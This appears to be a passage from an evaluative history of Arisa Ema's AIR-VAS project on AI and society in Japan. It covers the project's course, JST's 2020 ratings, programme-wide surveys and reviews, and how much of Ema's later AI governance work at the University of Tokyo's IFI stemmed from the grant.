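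The course had 13 classes in its first year. Ema taught it with two other professors, Sakura and Shiroyama, and guests spoke on subjects including humanoid robots, automated financial advice, constitutional law and military uses of civilian technology. The lecture reports in *2017 Scuedule* (Ema, Masaoka and colleagues, 2017) include a discussion of *Ethically Aligned Design*. Some in the class pointed out that the people who create AI would see regulation as a constraint on research. There was also a suggestion that guidelines should prioritise teaching about AI in primary schools.

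One of these classes best illustrates the awareness that AIR-VAS aimed to create. Ema asked groups of four or five students to sort everyday tasks by whether they would want a machine to do them and whether a machine could do them within ten years. When students disagreed, they split the task into smaller ones. A group that couldn't agree about cooking, for example, might agree to keep the cooking and give the washing-up to a machine.

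Tasuku Jinnai, an engineering student, had assumed that people brush their teeth only because they have to. But several classmates cared about doing it themselves and did not want a machine to take over. Jinnai concluded that engineers should find out which everyday activities people value for their own sake before trying to automate them. Another student, Takeyo Todo, noticed that groups disagreed more about daily habits than about elections or care work. Todo thought this was because the students had similar educations and social experience.

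These are only two accounts, and students writing for a course website have some reason to be positive. Still, Jinnai describes a particular belief that changed and what changed it, and Ema's reports on the software contain nothing as specific. Neither student mentions any software, so a good exercise and a mixed class may have been enough without it.

### Breaking Down Silos

The group described its way of working in *Breaking Down Silos*, a paper that Ema and nine colleagues presented in Denver in May 2017 at CHI, a leading conference on human-computer interaction. According to Ema's reports, it covers AIR's organisation and activities and the discussion process that lets people from different fields run a project together. KAIST, a South Korean science and technology university, later invited the group to give a talk about it.

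The project began with AIR's flat structure, and members made decisions together at meetings. JST's *Acceptable Intelligence with Responsibility* presents this bottom-up approach as a way to stay free of commercial and political bias.

The members' roles did not stay fully equal, evidently because the project needed particular people to make sure things got done. By the 2017 fiscal year, Hattori was responsible for the core of the software, Osawa for its interface, Akiya for the fieldwork and oral histories, and Kanzaki for academic research on values. Ema set the overall direction and dealt with RISTEX. All members still belonged to both the research group and the software group.

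Ema acknowledged in the final report that the model had worked well for the project but that the group had not tested whether others could reproduce it. This is a large gap because HITE wanted general methods for its co-evolution platform. AIR had advantages that a new group would lack. It had spent about two years building a network across universities, industry and government before the project began, and an earlier grant to Ema, from April 2015 to March 2017, was already paying for work on a dialogue platform. Ema describes the same mix of researchers in *Dialogue Platform and Value Synthesis for AI Ethics and Systems*.

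A real test of the model would have been to help another team adopt it and see how that team managed without Ema. Konagaya's molecular robotics team would have been an obvious candidate because it had struggled to find common ground with ethicists.

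## Evaluations and the later record at the Institute for Future Initiatives

### The July 2020 verdict

JST evaluated AIR-VAS in July 2020, four months after the grant ended. It judged overall that the project had achieved "certain results", a common phrase in Japanese evaluations for a partial success. It also rated five aspects of the project separately.

| Aspect | Rating |
|---|---|
| Aims | Appropriate |
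| Management and activities | Appropriate to some extent |
| Results | Achieved, but limited |
| Prospects for further use | Some promise |
| Contribution to HITE | Partial |

Osawa's science fiction study received the same overall rating from JST in August 2022. Two projects that finished later were rated higher, with "sufficient results". One was a media project led by Masahiko Shoji, which JST praised for an exhibition about death and technology that led to a spin-off event with a private company. The other, led by Beverley Anne Yamamoto, designed a way for patients and the public to discuss medical AI, and JST was pleased that it would continue after the grant. Both higher-rated projects had made something that others could take over or that would continue, and the evaluators doubted that AIR-VAS had, though four ratings from different years are too few to rank the projects.

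They thought most highly of its network, which linked the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, RIKEN, start-ups and government. They said Ema's group had involved more people in three and a half years than they had expected. Abroad, the group had worked with the IEEE, The Future Society and the World Health Organization (WHO), and had made Japanese work better known by publishing in English. It had also held joint events with researchers from three other HITE projects.

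The evaluators also suggested that AIR-VAS had led AI researchers in Japan to begin thinking actively about the social effects of their work. This probably gives the project too much credit, because several ministries, the IEEE and the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence were raising the same questions at the time. The society published its ethical guidelines in 2017, early in the grant. According to the World Economic Forum, Ema sat on the committee responsible for them, so she did influence AI researchers, but her influence did not depend on this project.

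Most of the people in the network were promoting AI, and it had reached few who disliked the technology or had no interest in it. Fan writers and patients, for example, had little part in the case studies. The network also depended heavily on Ema, whose personal efforts accounted for most of the contact between its members. Osawa later led a HITE project, and another member, Reina Saijo, won a Toyota Foundation grant. But those were their own projects, so we can't tell from them whether the network could have run without Ema.

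The evaluators' harshest criticism was about academic value. They said the group had set no goal for examining its own activities and had left no time to analyse them, and had therefore produced little new knowledge and no new method. Ema's final report to JST lists five peer-reviewed papers and eight others, so the criticism was about a lack of analysis rather than a lack of publications.

HITE's managers deserve some of the blame for this, because they had asked grantees for public debate and policy proposals as well as papers. A group that does all this on a small budget will spend much of its time on events. The evaluators praised Ema's group for keeping up with changes in AI and choosing timely subjects, which must have left less time for reflection. But the managers had also asked for general methods, so the criticism is fair by the programme's own standard.

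### What the programme's survey and evaluation add

HITE's managers surveyed the projects between 13 October and 7 November 2023, and 16 of the 24 replied. Eleven said their research would not have happened without HITE, and eight said it had gone faster. Projects could choose more than one answer. Eight also said they would have studied something different under another programme. Thirteen said their networks among researchers had grown, and 11 said their contacts outside research had grown.

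Eleven of the 16 projects that replied is 69%, but the eight that did not reply could change that figure considerably. If all eight would have done their research anyway, the figure for all 24 is 46%, and if none would have, it is 79%. The people who replied also had a reason to answer favourably, because their field still depended on public funders. The managers used the answers as evidence of HITE's value when they argued in a report for more funding of the same type.

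The survey is weak evidence about AIR-VAS. JST did not name the projects that replied, so Ema's may not be among them. The growth in AIR-VAS's research network is credible because the evaluators had observed it independently. The claim that none of the research would have happened without the grant is much less credible, since some of it was under way beforehand. If Ema's team did reply, "accelerated" would have been the more accurate answer.

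A JST committee of eight people with no stake in HITE evaluated the whole programme in April 2024. It praised the partnership with Britain, the HITE booklets and joint work with other JST programmes, including one on connecting brains to AI. It was much less satisfied with the co-evolution platform. It said the goal had been too vague for anyone to decide whether HITE had built the platform or, if not, what had gone wrong. It thought the projects had tested parts of a prototype, and that there was still no clear prospect of keeping it going.

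JST had warned HITE's managers five years earlier, in its mid-term evaluation of March 2019, that the platform's final form was unclear, and had asked who would use it once the programme ended. JST also wanted more companies, non-profit organisations and members of the public involved, so the narrowness of Ema's network was partly a programme-wide problem.

The managers looked for a successor. They considered an independent association, but thought it would need a strong, steady sponsor and was not very realistic. Universities could offer more ELSI courses, though each would have to decide that for itself. Some had recently set up ELSI research centres, and sharing HITE's contacts and know-how with them seemed practical. JST could not easily run a permanent body of its own. The closing report called for continued grants in the same field and warned that the platform's material would soon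 be out of date if research stopped.

Generative AI made that warning more urgent. HITE last called for projects in 2019, so it never sought any aimed directly at the chatbots and image generators that became popular from 2022. Eight years after Ema's group set out to break down silos, the 2024 committee observed that many organisations were studying AI separately, with few links between them, and called this a "silo effect".

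### The path to IFI

Ema moved to the Institute for Future Initiatives (IFI) through a merger. *Ema Arisa 江間 有沙*, a record kept by Japan's National Institute of Informatics, lists Ema at the University of Tokyo's College of Arts and Sciences in 2015 and 2016, then at the university's Policy Alternatives Research Institute in 2017 and 2018. The university merged that institute with a sustainability research group in April 2019 to create IFI, according to IFI's *About IFI*. Ema was a project lecturer at IFI from that year and an associate professor from 2021. The grant doesn't explain why the later work was at IFI, though it may have helped Ema's career.

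IFI's AI governance project is more closely linked to AIR-VAS. It began in 2018, halfway through the grant and before IFI existed. The University of Tokyo's *AI Governance Project* describes its subject as discussions in Japan and abroad about technology and society, which is very close to AIR-VAS's work. Ema's final report presented the project as a place to continue collecting information after AIR-VAS ended.

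The same report described a Toyota Foundation grant as a base for further international work and field studies. Ema dated the grant to fiscal 2019, but the Toyota Foundation's *2018年度助成プロジェクト実施報告会* (2021) lists Ema among the recipients for fiscal 2018, the first year of its scheme on advanced technology and society. The dates may differ because work started some time after selection.

Hideaki Shiroyama, a professor of public administration, connects HITE and IFI more directly than any of these projects. Shiroyama headed the Policy Alternatives Research Institute from 2010 to 2014 and became deputy director of IFI in 2019, according to a University of Tokyo profile. Kiichi Fujiwara was director when IFI opened, the institute announced at the time. Shiroyama became an adviser to HITE in May 2016, in time for the first selection, and was deputy supervisor from January 2017. It is unclear whether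 Shiroyama assessed the proposal from a colleague at the same university.

Outside HITE, Shiroyama and Ema also taught the course on AI and society together and wrote about AI governance. From fiscal 2018 to 2021, Shiroyama led a research grant on the global governance of information technology and biotechnology that supported some of Ema's work. In October 2020 he moderated a Toyota Foundation workshop at which Ema spoke. Even without AIR-VAS, Ema would probably have had a senior colleague at IFI who shared her interests and had a grant to pursue them.

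### How much came from the grant

Some of Ema's later standing clearly originated before the grant. In October 2016, a month before the grant began, she joined two subcommittees of a communications ministry council on AI. One dealt with principles for developing AI, and the other, which Shiroyama chaired, dealt with its effects. HITE's closing report lists this appointment among its researchers' outside activities, so readers could easily assume it resulted from the programme.

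The core of the network also predated the grant. In 2016 AIR published a survey of opinions about AI, with funding from other grants. Eleven of the survey's 12 authors were among the 18 members of AIR-VAS. The grant mainly added an outer circle of doctors, security specialists, lawyers and foreign organisations.

The clearest products of the grant are the discussion software and the long series of meetings. Publications are harder to assign because researchers often credit several grants for the same paper. Ema's final report lists the first robot hotel paper as an output of AIR-VAS, while NII's record lists it under Ema's earlier grant on dialogue about AI. The paper about the IEEE workshops appears in the final report and under Shiroyama's grant, and three grants supported the medical AI classification. Crediting several grants is normal practice, but anyone adding up the outputs of each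 grant would count some of them more than once.

The evaluators also listed an "AI risk governance model" among the project's outputs. This was probably the Risk Chain Model, a method for companies that offer AI services, which Ema published with Takashi Matsumoto in 2020. A company starts with an outcome it wants to prevent and sorts the possible causes into three layers: the AI system and its data, the company's own conduct, and how customers use the service. It then traces how a problem could pass from one layer to another to decide where to put safeguards.

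If a program for screening job applications favours men because of the data it learned from, the developer could correct the data, the provider could check the results regularly and warn its customers, and recruiters could review rejected applications. No single safeguard has to be perfect. This approach is sensible because many failures of AI services involve people as well as software. But it works only if somebody thinks of the bad outcome beforehand, and a company that never talks to job applicants may well miss some. The evaluators raised a different problem, which they had also raised about the medical types. Their inclusion of the model suggests that it was linked to AIR-VAS, but does not establish who paid for it.

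Several later activities probably grew out of contacts made or strengthened during the grant. The best documented is Ema's work with Fumiko Kudo, who assisted AIR-VAS with its research. According to Ema's website, Ema, Kudo and Toshiya Jitsuzumi jointly received a Rakuten technology award in November 2025. The Toyota Foundation grant is probably another example, since Ema planned to use it to continue the same work. Ema also became a WHO expert on the ethics and governance of AI in health in 2019, the year the medical seminars began. The seminars may not have led to the appointment, but they gave Ema more to contribute.

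The two policy recommendations of October 2023 had mixed origins. One discussed the main issues in the Council of Europe's AI treaty, which governments were still negotiating, and how Japan should respond. Ema wrote it with Nakagawa of PATH-AI, but the two also had RIKEN in common. Ema had already written a chapter on Japan with Shiroyama for a 2020 report by the council's committee on AI, and NII's record credits the chapter to Shiroyama's grant. HITE may have helped to bring Ema and Nakagawa together, but the subject came at least partly from elsewhere.

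The other recommendation covered how to put AI auditing into practice. It fits Ema's work at the Japan Deep Learning Association, an industry body, where Ema chaired a group on AI governance and how to evaluate it. That group published a report on putting AI governance into practice in July 2023, three months before the recommendation. AIR-VAS had paid little attention to auditing, so its influence on the recommendation was probably indirect.

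IFI's work on principles has more in common with AIR-VAS. In a March 2023 working paper, Ema wrote that AI governance involves arguments about values and that many kinds of people need to keep taking part in them. AIR-VAS had the same premise, although NII's record credits the paper to Shiroyama's grant. The same month, IFI's AI Governance Project published recommendations for that year's G7 summit in Hiroshima, calling on countries to coordinate their rules and risk assessment tools while adapting them to local conditions and particular uses. Japan had proposed draft AI guidelines to its G7 partners in 2016, before AIR-VAS began, and the project hoped that the 2023 summit would have a similar influence.

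The grant therefore looks like one of several causes of IFI's AI governance work. It gave an existing group more than three years of funding and a reason to meet people outside its usual circle. It also came at a good time, because Ema found it easier to join international networks after starting work in 2016. But Ema already had colleagues, a government role and another grant before AIR-VAS began, and Shiroyama's support would have been available anyway. Without HITE, similar work would probably still exist, perhaps with fewer foreign partners and less experience of medicine.

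### The record up to 2026

Ema's government work grew after 2016. It included roles in a communications ministry group on AI governance, from November 2018, and in the Cabinet Office council behind Japan's 2019 *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*. Ema joined the government's AI Strategy Council in May 2023 and the United Nations' High-level Advisory Body on AI that October.

NII's record for 2026 lists Ema as an associate professor at Tokyo College, an institute for advanced study at the University of Tokyo. In April 2025 the Institute for Future Initiatives listed both Ema and Shiroyama as affiliated faculty, meaning their main posts were elsewhere in the university.

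IFI and Tokyo College had already held a networking event on AI governance together on 28 March 2024, in HITE's last week. IFI explained that Europe and America were leading the debate on AI ethics, and that their concerns did not always match those of Japanese companies and officials. The event brought people from Japanese companies and government together with members of the Global Partnership on AI, an international body. It had much in common with an AIR-VAS workshop, including a focus on people already working with AI.

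More recent work has been more practical. A series of events called "Dealing with the Brussels Effect" covers how Japanese companies should prepare for the European Union's AI Act, and registration for the sixth opened in December 2025. The AI governance project has also studied the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative under which companies describe how they manage AI risks. In mid-2025 the project published recommendations based on interviews with participating organisations, followed in November by a handbook and worksheet on AI governance. These give companies something they can use without Ema present, which the evaluators had found lacking in AIR-VAS.

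It is uncertain who pays for this work now. In HITE's closing report, its managers warned that most researchers who advise on AI policy were, as far as they had heard, volunteering their time with no system to support them. They did not say whether this applied to Ema. The government needs such researchers because the officials who represent Japan in international talks change posts often, while researchers can follow a subject for years and keep doing new work on it. The managers asked for steady funding, and the 2024 committee agreed, adding that RISTEX should consider acting as a permanent base for such research itself.
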